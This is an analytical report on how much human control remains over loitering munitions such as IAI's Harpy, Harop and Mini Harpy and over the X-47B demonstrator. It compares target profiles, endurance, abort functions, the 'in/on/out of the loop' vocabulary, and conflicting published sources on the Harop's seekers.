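# Human Supervision of Loitering Munitions and Autonomous Combat Aircraft, from the Harop to the X-47B

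## What these systems are and what human supervision means

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It flies to an area and circles until its sensors or a distant operator find a target, then dives into the target and explodes. Engineers developed the first ones in the 1980s and early 1990s to destroy air defence radars; armies now also use them against tanks, artillery and people. An uncrewed combat aircraft is reusable and is designed to release its weapons and return. News reports and campaigns often call both "killer robots", but the two differ greatly in what their onboard computers do and in what remains for people to supervise.

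### Between missile and aircraft

Loitering munitions vary widely in endurance. The American Switchblade, which fits in a backpack, can circle for ten minutes, and the Israeli Harpy NG for nine hours, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017). *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) distinguishes them from other weapons by their combination of high mobility, fairly low cost and expendability.

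A loitering munition can be launched towards an area before anyone knows exactly what it will hit. A cruise missile is also expendable and can stay in the air for hours, but its operators choose the target before launch, and it follows a programmed route to the target's location.

A loitering munition can search a wider area for longer than a homing missile can, though its sensor may be no more sophisticated. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) draw this distinction in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* by comparing two weapons that home in on radars. The Harpy, a loitering munition, has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. The American HARM missile covers at most 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is airborne for about four and a half minutes. Because a HARM cannot fly around looking for a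 radar, the crew launching it must have a particular one in mind or they waste the missile.

Scharre and Horowitz reserved the term "loitering munition" for weapons that select their own targets, and by that definition they found only one in service, the Harpy. Common usage has since become much broader. Most weapons now called loitering munitions carry a camera and a radio link, and SIPRI found as early as 2017 that the large majority were remotely controlled. The category also overlaps with missiles. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone is ordinarily described as a missile, but its crew can assign it an area to search for armoured vehicles, much as they would a loitering munition.

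Reusable armed drones are easier to distinguish from loitering munitions. The MQ-9 Reaper, which a crew on the ground pilots remotely, fires missiles and lands again, while a loitering munition has its warhead in the fuselage and destroys itself in the attack. A loitering munition can also be far cheaper. Bode and Watts give the price of a Switchblade 300 as probably around $50,000 and that of some versions of the Reaper as $32 million. The warhead matters more than the price for questions of control, because flying a Reaper and releasing its weapon are separate acts, whereas the last stretch of a loitering munition's flight is the attack.

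The Reaper fits the definition of an uncrewed combat aircraft, but writers often reserve that term for faster designs built to survive air defences and fly most of a mission under computer control. A mission operator directs such an aircraft by giving commands to its computer, and has no stick or throttle.

Three systems show the range:

- **The Harpy.** Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy the radars of air defence systems. It carries an anti-radiation seeker, a sensor that detects radar emissions and guides the weapon to their source.
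- **The Harop.** IAI began work on this relative of the Harpy in the late 1990s and unveiled it in 2009. It adds a camera and a two-way data link to a ground control station, where an operator can choose a target on video, and IAI advertises it for valuable targets that move or appear only briefly.
- **The X-47B.** Northrop Grumman built this tailless jet for the US Navy under a contract of 2007, to show that an aircraft without a pilot could work from an aircraft carrier. It was a demonstrator: each of its two weapons bays had room for a 2,000-pound bomb, but one held instruments and the other nothing, as Popular Science's *I Am Warplane* reported before the first carrier landing.

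### The steps of a mission

An attack by any of these machines would consist of a series of tasks that engineers can automate one at a time. Bode and Watts, like SIPRI, describe existing weapons and aircraft in which software performs nearly every one of these tasks.

| Step | The task | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Set the route, the area and the kind of target | Turn photographs of ships into stored target models, with an operator's help |
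| Launch | Get the aircraft into the air | Run a fixed take-off routine |
| Navigate | Reach the area | Follow coordinates, or plan a route within set limits |
| Search | Sweep the area | Fly a pattern with a seeker or camera switched on |
| Identify | Establish what a sensor reading represents | Compare the reading with stored descriptions |
| Select | Settle on one target | Rank candidates by preset rules |
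| Approve | Authorise the attack on that target | Nothing: a designer can only leave this step out |
| Attack | Dive, or release a weapon | Track the target and steer to impact |
| Abort | Break off an attack that has begun | Return to circling if a radar's signal disappears |

A reusable aircraft must also return and land. The order can vary, since a munition may search, find nothing worth attacking and search again.

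A weapon can automate some steps of an attack and leave others to a person. In an interview quoted by Bode and Watts, the marketing chief of the Switchblade's maker explained that the operator does not fly the weapon but indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies there. The operator still has to search for targets. In other weapons, software detects and ranks targets, and an operator decides whether to fire.

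Selecting a target and applying force to it are the two steps that matter most legally and morally. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls them the "critical functions" of a weapon, as distinct from flying, navigating or landing. It counts searching, identifying and tracking as part of selecting. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon by the same two functions, in a definition that Watts quotes to the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

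A machine that performs the critical functions relies on a target profile, a stored description, such as a radar signal or a class of image, that a sensor reading must match before the system treats something as a target. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* calls it a "generalized approximation of a type of target". A profile for a tank might specify a shape and a height, but not whether the crew has surrendered or civilians are sheltering behind it. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that someone who launches a weapon based on a profile alone cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

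### Automated flight is not automated targeting

Designers automated flight first, and it remains the most commonly automated function. SIPRI's dataset of April 2017 covered 381 military systems, armed and unarmed. Of the 336 that could move, 277 could do so without an operator's direct involvement. Software supported some part of targeting in at least 154 systems. In 50 of those it only advised a person who decided whether to attack, and 49 could attack without a person making that decision. The counts are old, but the distinction between autonomous flight and autonomous targeting still holds, because an aircraft that flies itself may have no means of finding a target.

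The Harpy is a simpler flier than the X-47B but much more autonomous in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. It flies a simple programmed route to its area and can then destroy a radar that no person has picked out. The X-47B never attacked anything, though it could adjust its approach to a moving ship, which is difficult for even the best human pilots.

Descriptions of these systems regularly confuse autonomous flight with autonomous targeting. Popular Science introduced the X-47B as "the world's first autonomous warplane" and as a "man-on-the-loop system", because people kept control of the general mission while the aircraft's computer handled each moment of it. The second phrase describes how the aircraft flies, but next to the word "warplane" it is easy to read as a description of how it bombs. An ICRC web page that warns of weapons which "select and engage targets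 without human intervention" carries a photograph of the same aircraft, which was unarmed. The concern has some basis, since the Navy was exploring what an armed successor might do, but the X-47B's ability to find a ship's deck is not evidence that software can tell a tank from a school bus.

Manufacturers' brochures need the same careful reading. IAI advertises the Harop for "autonomous platform operation" and also as a weapon with a human in the loop. These descriptions are consistent if the first refers to the flight and the second to the attack.

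### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human supervision has three terms:

- **Human in the loop:** the system attacks only after a person approves the specific target.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** once activated, the system selects and attacks targets with no person able or required to step in.

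These labels describe a task and mean little unless that task is specified. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a landmine and a toaster both leave the human out of the loop. A weapon can also change category between or during missions if its crew can switch modes.

Specialists classify the same arrangement differently. When software finds a target and a person then approves the attack, SIPRI classifies this as "in the loop" because the person retains the decision. A table in Bode and Watts, which follows the roboticist Noel Sharkey, classifies approval of a target that the system has identified as "on the loop". It reserves "in the loop" for people who deliberate about the target themselves or choose from a list. Under the definitions above, such approval counts as "in the loop".

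DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US military should abandon the "loop" vocabulary. One complaint is that the label depends on which process is being described. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. The more serious complaint is that the labels set no minimum for what the person knows or does. DiNapoli gives the example of the army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but in so little time that some critics consider the human effectively out of the loop.

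The label "human in the loop" can cover very different degrees of supervision. Suppose two munitions carry the same warhead, and neither will attack until an operator presses a button. The first munition's operator watches live video of a truck for four minutes and sees who gets in and out. The munition has enough fuel to circle for another hour, and the operator can still abort during the dive if a bus pulls up. The second munition's operator sees only a map symbol labeled "military vehicle" and a six-second countdown, and the radio link closes once the operator presses the button. This operator must either trust the symbol or let the countdown expire, with no way to find out, as the first operator could, that the truck belongs to a bakery.

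DiNapoli is right that the label cannot distinguish between these two, but it is still useful because it shows whether a person must act before the attack can proceed.

### Automatic, autonomous, intelligent

Engineers often rank machines by complexity. Automatic devices, such as tripwires, are the simplest and have a fixed mechanical response. Automated systems follow more elaborate rules, and autonomous ones choose among courses of action in ways that nobody can fully predict from the rules. There is no agreed boundary between these categories. Popular Science insisted that the X-47B was autonomous and "fundamentally different" from automated aircraft, while SIPRI prefers "automatic" for the self-landing of military aircraft in general, because the software follows strict predefined rules. Politics also affects the choice of term. Bode and Watts note that some parties to the international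 debate prefer "automation" because it sounds familiar and predictable.

In the plainest and least troublesome usage for this report, a function is autonomous when a machine performs it without human input once someone has switched it on. Autonomy doesn't require artificial intelligence, a loose term for techniques that include software that learns from examples. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found references to AI in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. The Harpy can select a radar by comparing signals with a stored list. The sophistication of a weapon's or aircraft's software therefore doesn't show whether people still perform the critical functions.

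### Two questions to ask of any system

For each weapon, it is more useful to ask what a person decided and when the last point of intervention came than to rely on the loop labels or the word "autonomous", which don't describe what an operator can do. The last point of intervention is the last moment when a person could still change or stop what the system was about to do.

The first question follows the reasoning of Scharre and Horowitz, who based their definitions on the human's decision and did not use the word "decision" for anything the weapon does. A person may have decided to destroy one particular radar, or any radar of a certain type within a certain area over the next few hours. These decisions differ greatly in how much the person had to know.

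When people can last intervene is a separate question from who chooses the target. The crew of a fire-and-forget missile choose an exact target but cannot intervene after launch, and a cruise missile without a data link may arrive hours later at a place that has changed. The latest Tomahawk cruise missile that Scharre and Horowitz describe has a link for retargeting in flight, so people can intervene later, and they still choose the target. In the supervised automatic modes of ship and air defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot, nobody picks the individual incoming missile, but an operator watches throughout and can halt the system, though perhaps only after a first mistaken shot.

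Design documents and advertisements can show how a weapon was designed to work and be supervised, but not how a crew used it. Bode and Watts could not verify from public sources whether and when operators run the Harpy and the Harop in autonomous or manual modes. An "abort" function in a brochure is therefore evidence that a person could have stopped an attack, but not that anyone was watching.

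## The Harpy and other radar-hunting munitions: control set before launch

Most loitering munitions circle to give an operator time to decide when and what to strike, which the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) treats as a defining feature. The Harpy circles because the radar it is meant to destroy may not be switched on yet. The people who launch it make their choices on the ground beforehand, and in the basic version no operator has to be watching when the radar comes on.

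### A mission from programming to impact

The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), produced with IAI's help, describes a Harpy mission in detail. Operators program the munition on the ground, and a rocket booster pushes it out of a canister, normally on a truck. Its wings unfold, a piston engine takes over, and it flies by itself to the loitering area the operators set, where it circles and searches.

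A radar finds aircraft by sending out radio pulses and picking up the echoes, so anyone with the right receiver can locate it while it is on. The Harpy searches for radars by receiving these pulses with its anti-radiation seeker. Software then compares their "signature" with a stored database of known air defence systems. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, describe this step as a search for radio frequencies that someone specified beforehand. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives at its source. It can dive vertically, which IAI emphasises because most air defence systems have a blind spot directly overhead.

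If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy automatically breaks off its attack and returns to circling. The loss of the signal triggers this abort, without any judgement about whether the attack is still a good idea. The enemy's radar crew can therefore stop the attack by switching off the radar, even though the crew that launched a Harpy without a data link cannot call it off. But the radar is no use to the air defences while it is off, and the Harpy may still be overhead when it comes back on.

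In Scharre and Horowitz's account, the operator decides to launch a weapon that will seek out and destroy a general class of targets over a wide area, but does not choose a specific target. So a person sets the class of radar, the area and, at least roughly, the period, by choosing when to launch a munition with a known endurance. Which radar the Harpy hits, and exactly when, depends on which matching radar transmits within the seeker's reach, so the human is out of the loop for both critical functions.

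One set of choices made before launch can also cover many attacks. According to Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*, a battery of the Harpy NG, the version IAI unveiled in 2016, has a command vehicle and three launchers that hold 12 munitions each. The crew can fire the munitions together or separately.

### Nine hours between decision and impact

Watts and Bode, citing IAI's product page, list a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours. Ynetnews gives the Harpy NG's average speed as 120 kilometres an hour. Suppose a crew launches one at six in the morning towards an area 200 kilometres away. It arrives at about twenty to eight and can circle until three in the afternoon. If a matching radar first switches on at five to three, the impact comes almost nine hours after the last human decision, which was to launch. If staff officers chose the area from reports received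 at eight the previous evening, that information is about 19 hours old at impact.

Public figures for range and endurance differ, but the differences don't change the example much. Scharre and Horowitz used a range of 500 kilometres with the same nine-hour limit, which would leave less time for circling after the transit. Ynetnews describes nine hours as a 40 percent improvement on the previous model, so the older Harpy would have managed about six and a half. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) gives the Harpy NG about six hours of loitering, perhaps because it leaves out the flight to the area. On any of these figures, the gap can last about six hours or more.

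The situation can change a lot in that time. The radar the staff intended to hit may have been moved, and another of the same model may have been set up behind a school. Families fleeing the fighting may have stopped beside it. Friendly troops may have captured the site and started running the radar themselves, or the two governments may have agreed to a ceasefire. None of this changes the pulses the seeker receives, and without a data link nobody can update the munition.

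*Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (Stop Killer Robots, 2022) raises concerns about uncertainty over when and where force will be used in places with many different civilians and civilian objects. It gives this as the reason many current loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval before they strike.

CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, finds the same design more reassuring. It argues that the Harpy remains predictable because it cannot learn or change its rules, and will engage only targets inside an area and a frequency range that a person selected. The rule is predictable, but a crew that knows the Harpy will dive on a matching signal may not know what will be next to the transmitter when it strikes.

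A careful crew can reduce the uncertainty by setting a small search area far from any town and holding the launch until it expects the radars to come on. Bode and Watts want states to adopt legally binding limits on how long and over how large an area such weapons may operate, and to ban loitering munitions that function as autonomous weapons from populated areas.

### Is it just a slower missile?

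An anti-radiation missile such as the HARM also homes in on radar signals, and its crew generally cannot recall it either. The Harpy can fly for nine hours, 120 times as long as the HARM's four and a half minutes. One could therefore argue that the Harpy differs from weapons that armed forces accepted long ago only in how long it flies and how much area it covers.

Fire-and-forget weapons complete an attack on their own once a person has fired them. The think tank CNAS (2021) traces them back to the 1940s and cites the BAT, a radar-guided glide bomb that the US Navy used against ships in 1945.

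Some homing missiles look for their targets after launch. In Scharre and Horowitz's example, a pilot fires an air-to-air missile that holds no data on any particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, turns on its seeker and looks for anything that meets its parameters. This is much like a Harpy, except that the pilot has arranged the shot so that only the intended aircraft will be in the seeker's view when it turns on.

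The argument from degree is weaker here because the pilot, like a HARM crew, must have a target in mind, and a munition that can search for hours removes that requirement. *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (Lipton, 2023) quotes Scharre's comparison of a homing missile to a police dog sent to run down a suspect. Extending that comparison, launching a Harpy is like releasing the dog into a district to find anyone of a certain description, which is a different decision for the police even if the dog is equally well trained.

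The difference between the Harpy and the HARM depends as much on how crews use the Harpy as on its hardware. A crew could send a Harpy after one known radar, with a tiny loitering area drawn around it. That would be nearly the same decision a HARM crew makes, but based on older information. Missions could range from this to an all-day sweep of a province, with no natural point at which one kind of decision becomes the other. Judging the control over a particular Harpy mission therefore requires knowing the area and hours the crew set, as well as which weapon it used.

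Even when a munition can search for a long time, its crew still needs some idea of where the targets are, although IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. In the 1980s the US Navy had a similar weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which it could fire over the horizon to search for Soviet ships. It left service in the 1990s. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre reports an explanation from naval officers, which he calls anecdotal, that nobody had really worked out how to use the missile because officers did not know where to fire it without some idea of where the ships were. It is probably easier to know where to send a Harpy, because air defence radars tend to protect places that an attacker already knows about.

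### What a radar signal shows and leaves out

A radar signal is a narrower target profile than an image. An object matches only if it is transmitting at that moment and its signal resembles that of a known air defence radar, so buses, tractors and people do not match.

Images give software more chances to make mistakes than radar signals do. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a possible munition with an image classifier, software trained on pictures, that would check one image after another until it found a Russian tank. A tank looks different from the side and from above, in snow and under netting, and other tracked vehicles have similar shapes. The classifier may also mistake a burned-out tank for a working one, whereas a radar must be switched on to transmit.

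The profile is also legally attractive. Bode and Watts would restrict autonomous targeting to objects that are military by nature, and a missile battery's radar is among the clearest examples.

How narrow the profile is in practice depends on the stored descriptions. IAI extended the Harpy NG's seeker to much lower frequencies so that it would cover all types of air defence radar. The software still compares the signals it detects with the database, so the wider frequency range does not by itself loosen the profile. But civil air traffic radars also use some of the lower bands, so more now depends on how well the people who compile the database can tell one transmitter from another.

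Even a perfect match identifies only the transmitter. The seeker cannot detect civilian contractors repairing the radar or a family in the house next door, and the Harpy NG carries 15 kilograms of explosive. The match also does not show which side owns the radar. Russia and Ukraine both entered the war of 2022 with the S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence system, and a captured S-300 radar sends the same pulses as before. Operators can deal with this only by choosing an area where they expect no friendly radar of the same type, so this problem, too, depends on how recent their information is.

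### Versions that change the control

Armed forces have practical reasons to want a radio link to their munitions after launch. Scharre lists the risks of hitting civilians or friendly forces and of wasting an expensive weapon. The main argument against depending on a link is that enemy jamming may make the weapon useless. IAI has sold designs that address both concerns.

In the early 2000s IAI was developing a Harpy with a data link and a camera beside its anti-radiation seeker. Flight International contrasted it with the existing model, which dived once it detected an emission. Crews would send a "squadron" of the new munitions to an area, where they would circle and receive continuous updates on potential targets.

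The magazine described two levels of operator control. In one report, a ground station or an aircraft sets the priority in which the munitions attack. An operator could rank long-range radars above short-range ones, for example, but software would still select the individual radar. In another report, about a $100 million sale to China, an operator can select the target by allocating a Harpy to a specific emitter. In both cases a person can influence the attack while the munition circles and the link holds, but neither report establishes whether the operator could also stop a dive.

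Watts and Bode record the data link as one of several upgrades to the Harpy. Yet IAI's brochure *HARPY* (October 2025) advertises a fire-and-forget, "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and does not mention a link. Two weapons called Harpy may therefore differ considerably in how late an operator can intervene. IAI developed the camera and the link further in the Harop, whose operator picks the target on video.

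**The Harpy NG's fallback instructions.** Operators can program the Harpy NG with several attack scenarios. Ynetnews reports that if the primary target is absent, the munition goes on to a secondary target or crashes in a preset area. This gives operators more control over how the mission ends, but they must still make every decision before launch, including choosing a crash site that will be empty hours later.

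The secondary target could be under tighter human control than the primary one. Scharre counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if, after losing contact with its operators, it attacks only fixed targets that a person has already selected. Ynetnews does not specify whether the Harpy NG's secondary target is a particular building or radar site, or another class of radar. A particular site would fit Scharre's description, and the mission would switch from a target that software selects to one that a person chose. With another class of radar, software would still select the target.

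**The Mini Harpy**, a smaller munition that IAI unveiled in 2019, carries both an anti-radiation seeker and a day-and-night camera. IAI offers it with a man in the loop or with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". According to The Aviationist, it can attack a transmitting radar autonomously, while an operator guides it by camera against targets that do not transmit. Watts and Bode describe how the two sensors can work together. When the seeker detects a signal, it can direct the camera to the source so that an operator can look before approving the attack. This would give the operator a chance to notice a school near the radar, which the signal would not reveal.

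It is unclear whether an operator can call off an attack in autonomous mode. The Aviationist reports that the operator can abort until the last moment in either mode, while Watts and Bode, drawing on IAI's announcement, attribute that ability to the mode with a human in the loop. If the Aviationist is right, a person remains on the loop in autonomous mode; otherwise the person may be out of it. It is also unclear how far the autonomy extends beyond radars. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of targets "of all types", and a few lines later a man in the loop to avoid collateral damage. "Automatic search and engagement" could mean that software attacks whatever the camera finds, or only that it handles the steps before and after an operator's approval.

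The Mini Harpy's shorter flight at least limits how out of date a decision can become. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* gives an endurance of 120 minutes, IAI's product page at least 80, and the 2025 brochure one hour. The operator may have much less time than that to approve an attack. Boaz Levy, an IAI executive, told Janes that the company had designed the weapon for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. An operator who takes time to examine such a target may lose it, which gives a crew in a hurry a reason to prefer the autonomous option.

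Taiwan's state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, first displayed the **Chien Hsiang** in 2017. Watts and Bode cite a description of it as a near-copy of the Harpy, but the institute's officials call the resemblance coincidental. Analysts describe it as a fire-and-forget weapon that might be able to operate without a human in the loop. It too can break off an attack and resume circling when a radar shuts down. The institute planned to build 104, and reports in 2022 gave 2025 as the delivery date.

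Its advertised range is 1,000 kilometres and its endurance five hours, which implies a speed of 200 kilometres an hour and leaves no time to search at full range. Sent half that distance, it could circle for about two and a half hours. Officials add that after losing a radar's signal it can keep flying for more than 500 kilometres in case the radar comes back on, which would also take about two and a half hours. The longest possible delay between the last human decision and an attack is therefore shorter than with a Harpy, but the attack can happen much further from the launch site. The institute's promotional material shows an attack on what appears to be a Chinese aircraft carrier group at sea, where few civilians would be near the radar. Commentators also mention China's S-400 air defence systems as targets, and civilians may well live near those on land.

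### Whether anyone has used it this way in war

Nobody has publicly established whether the Harpy has attacked in war in its autonomous mode. Watts and Bode list the armed forces of Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as owners, and Defense Update adds Chile's. Ownership does not show how a crew would set up the weapon, or whether the rules of engagement, which Watts and Bode describe as uncertain, would allow it to select targets.

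IAI's more recent claims do not fill the gap. Its October 2025 Harpy brochure advertises "Remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but names no war, date or mode of operation. The same words appear in IAI's *HAROP* (2025), from the same month, so they may be stock text for the whole product family. The Harpy brochure also mentions over 40 years of field operational experience, although the weapon entered service only in the early 1990s.

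Even a confirmed Harpy strike on a radar would not show whether the munition selected the target itself, because an operator might have assigned that radar over a data link. Determining this would require the mission settings and any record of commands after launch, or a reliable account from the crew.

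## The Harop: an operator who chooses the target by video

The Harop can circle for nine hours, as the Harpy can, but it searches with a camera. According to Israel Aerospace Industries, an operator on the ground or on a ship watches the video, picks out a target and orders the attack. The operator can therefore attack targets that give off no radar signal, such as tanks, command posts and supply depots, and can wait until the last minutes of the flight to choose one. Several analysts write that the Harop can also find and destroy radars with no human involved, which would put it in the same class as the Harpy.

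### From the canister to the dive

Before launch, the crew programs a loitering area, which IAI calls the "holding area". The Harop launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies to the area by itself, while an operator in a control shelter checks its position and status from time to time, according to The Aviationist. Perry (2009), in a short StrategyPage item, gives its speed as 100 knots (185 kilometres an hour). At that speed, it takes about 65 minutes to reach an area 200 kilometres away, which leaves nearly eight of the advertised nine hours for the search. The first Harops had less time, with an endurance of six hours according to FlightGlobal's *Israel special IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, published the year before the public unveiling.

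A crew may have several Harops in the air at once, and the operator picks one to search and attack while the rest wait. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) quotes IAI's description, in which the operator then directs this munition to the target area and "uses the video image to select a target". The camera works by day and night and, according to an IAI press release (2017), can look in every direction around the munition. The operator should therefore be able to keep watching one place while the Harop flies around it.

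The operator can also select the Harop's direction of approach and the angle of its dive, according to Vayu Aerospace's *IAI’s family of loitering weapons goes Naval (DefExpo 2020)* (2020), an article in an Indian aviation magazine. AINonline's *HAROP loiters with intent* (2009) explains that a near-vertical dive is useful in towns and hard to intercept. IAI's brochure of October 2025 says the Harop plans an attack route itself. The two accounts of control can both be true if the operator sets the direction and angle and the software works out a matching path.

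Once the operator gives the command, the Harop tracks the target, dives on it and explodes on impact without needing anyone to steer. Its software keeps the target in view while the munition, and perhaps the target, moves. If the chosen truck passes behind a similar one, the tracker could lock on to the wrong vehicle, and the Harop would then be following a truck the operator did not approve. Nobody would notice the error unless they were watching the dive.

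An operator who does notice can still abort the attack. The Harop then climbs away and goes back to circling, ready to attack the same target or another one. An IAI official says in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* that this is possible "seconds before striking". At the Harop's listed top speed of 417 kilometres an hour, an abort three seconds before impact would come about 350 metres from the target. After a completed attack, a second Harop can fly over and show the operator what the first one hit.

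The same official said that the operator decides when to attack and when to abort, while the Harop runs "its own automatic processes". The article does not list these processes. They must include tracking and keeping the aircraft stable, but a buyer would also want to know whether the software marks possible targets on the screen. Operators would count as choosing the target by video whether they searched for it themselves or clicked on a box the computer had drawn.

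### Area, route, approval and abort

Watts and Bode's entry on the Harop describes how humans control the area it flies to and its flight path, approve a target on video, and can abort the attack. These four controls differ a good deal in how much they protect people.

The choice of area is the Harop's least important safeguard. It is one of the few a Harpy crew has, but for the Harop it mostly determines what the operator can see. An area chosen from outdated intelligence may waste a flight, but it need not cause a bad strike, because an operator still has to pick the target.

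The operator controls the Harop's flight path, so an operator who can see only the roof of a shed can send the munition round to look at the door. The direction of attack also affects where the Harop would land if it missed. If it flies in along a village street, there are houses beyond the target, whereas if it crosses the street from the fields, there might be only a ditch. A careful operator could choose the approach to protect people nearby, although Vayu Aerospace describes this choice only as a way to suit different operations.

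A human is in the loop because the operator must approve the target on video. The operator has to choose one particular object and can see some of its surroundings. A Harop operator may see a children's playground next to a radar, whereas a Harpy's seeker cannot detect it. But much of what makes an attack lawful or unlawful cannot be seen from the air. Video of a bus, for example, does not show who is inside or where they are going.

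A Harpy aborts its attack if the target radar is switched off, but a Harop's operator can still see the radar through the camera. The Harop breaks off when its operator tells it to. On paper, the operator can therefore intervene until a few seconds before impact, whereas no one can stop a Harpy without a data link after launch by sending it a command.

To steer a Harop and approve or abort its attack, the operator needs a working radio link and enough time and attention to use it. An operator who has four Harops circling but can watch only one video feed at a time has much less control over each than the brochure suggests.

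### Does the Harop also home on radars?

Watts and Bode collected several descriptions of the Harop that leave the operator out. One analyst writes that it can "attack targets with no human intervention", for example by homing in on radar signals, and another calls it an anti-radiation weapon that finds radars autonomously. In 2017, SIPRI counted it as one of only four operational munitions that could find, track and attack targets by themselves after launch. Scharre and Horowitz had counted only the Harpy in 2015, when the Harop had already been on the market for six years.

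SIPRI describes two modes for the Harop, one with a human in the loop and one fully autonomous, and adds that the autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences. In such an attack, the Harop would rely on an anti-radar seeker, as the Harpy does. The claim that it can attack autonomously therefore depends on its having that seeker.

IAI does not advertise a radar-detecting seeker for the Harop. The company's current web page describes a search with an "electro-optic seeker", meaning a camera, and the October 2025 brochure lists a seeker for visible and infrared light. IAI would probably mention a radar-detecting seeker if the Harop had one, since *HARPY NG* (2025), a brochure from the same month, advertises a "state-of-the-art anti-radiation seeker". IAI also promotes the Mini Harpy as the "only loitering munition" with both kinds of sensor, which implies that the Harop does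 not have both. The claim is doubtful for the world market, because Watts and Bode list both for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, but it is presumably accurate for IAI's own products.

A company official told Vayu Aerospace that the "big difference" between the two weapons is that the Harop replaces the Harpy's radiation seeker with a camera and involves a human operator in the attack. In its 2017 press release, IAI likewise contrasts the autonomous, anti-radiation Harpy with the camera-guided Harop, which has a man in the loop. Watts and Bode list cameras as the Harop's only sensors, although they file it under "Anti-radiation systems" in their catalogue.

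Descriptions of the Harop as having two kinds of seeker go back at least to early 2009, when IAI unveiled the weapon in India. The Asian Defence's *IAI predicts big UAV market and unveils* (2009) reposted a blog item from that time in which the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman wrote that the Harop had a camera "in addition to its anti-radar homing system". Defense Update's *Israel Unveils “Harop” Loitering Anti-Missile Drone* also describes the camera as an addition to the Harpy's radar seeker.

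The two articles probably count as one source. Both list the same three differences from the Harpy's airframe, in the same order and nearly the same words, and both then mention a "vehicle-mounted container". Either one writer followed the other or both worked from the same handout.

Perry's item, from July 2009, repeats the three differences but describes the two sensors as "two modes of guidance", one by radar homing and one by operator. It also reports a line-of-sight control range of 150 kilometres for the Harop, which relays in each munition can extend. Defense Update gives those details for a different weapon, the Cutlass, which combined the Harpy's airframe with sensors from the American company Raytheon. IAI discussed the Cutlass with Raytheon in 1999. Perry, or Perry's source, seems to have merged the descriptions of the two weapons.

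The description no longer makes technical sense on Airforce Technology, an industry website, which also gives the Harop two guidance modes but describes the camera as part of the radar seeker. A few paragraphs earlier, the site says that a person in the control shelter approves or aborts attacks. An analyst who cites three or four such pages may think that sources broadly agree, when the pages are repeating a claim from the weeks around the unveiling.

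The original claim could still have been correct. Sweetman was writing about a presentation by IAI's marketing vice-president, so the detail about radar homing may have come from the company. IAI had also worked in the early 2000s on a Harpy with a camera beside its anti-radiation seeker, and the first Harop may have kept both. However, AINonline's report on the weapon's presentation at the Paris Air Show in June 2009 described a camera turret in the nose and an operator in control throughout, with no radar seeker.

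*Israel Missile*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, summarises a Jane's report from the same show. The summary calls the Harop an "anti-radar" drone that uses its camera turret to find the target and for "final homing". "Anti-radar" here refers to what the Harop attacks, but a reader who knew the Harpy could easily think it refers to how the Harop finds its way to the target.

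The Harop is easily confused with the Harpy. Writers often call it the "Harpy 2", which suggests an improved Harpy, but Watts and Bode trace the nickname to the two systems' similar canisters and ground stations. The confusion has grown since 2016 because the Harpy NG has the same airframe as the Harop. Two munitions that look much alike can now have different seekers and opposite arrangements for human control.

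The evidence supports IAI's account that the Harop it sells today has a camera and that a person picks the target. Some Harops may still have carried a radar seeker. IAI has tailored the weapon to customers, including by working with the German company Rheinmetall to meet Germany's requirements, and a brochure may not describe the version Israel's own forces fly.

A Harop could in principle also attack autonomously without relying on radar, if software chose a target from the camera's pictures. One sentence in IAI's brochure describes the Harop itself using its camera to "locate and identify" targets. The next paragraph describes a remote human in the loop supervising it, so the sentence probably means that the operator identifies targets with the Harop's camera. But the brochure does not rule out software doing some of the identification, and "man-in-the-loop attack" would still be accurate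 if the operator gave the final approval.

### A smaller Harop and a naval one

IAI has used the same form of control in two other versions. The Mini Harop, which first appeared in 2016 as the Green Dragon, is a battery-powered munition for small ground units and special forces. One vehicle can carry 16. Watts and Bode give its endurance as about 90 minutes, and Vayu Aerospace gives it as up to two hours. As with the larger weapon, IAI advertises a human in the loop and the ability to abort.

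The operator of a full-sized Harop sits in a shelter that may be 200 kilometres from the target, while a Mini Harop's operator holds a tablet-sized control panel and may be within 50 kilometres of the target, or much closer. A soldier near the fighting may know the ground better than someone in a distant shelter, and may have seen which house the gunfire came from. But that soldier may also be under fire, with nobody to ask for a second opinion.

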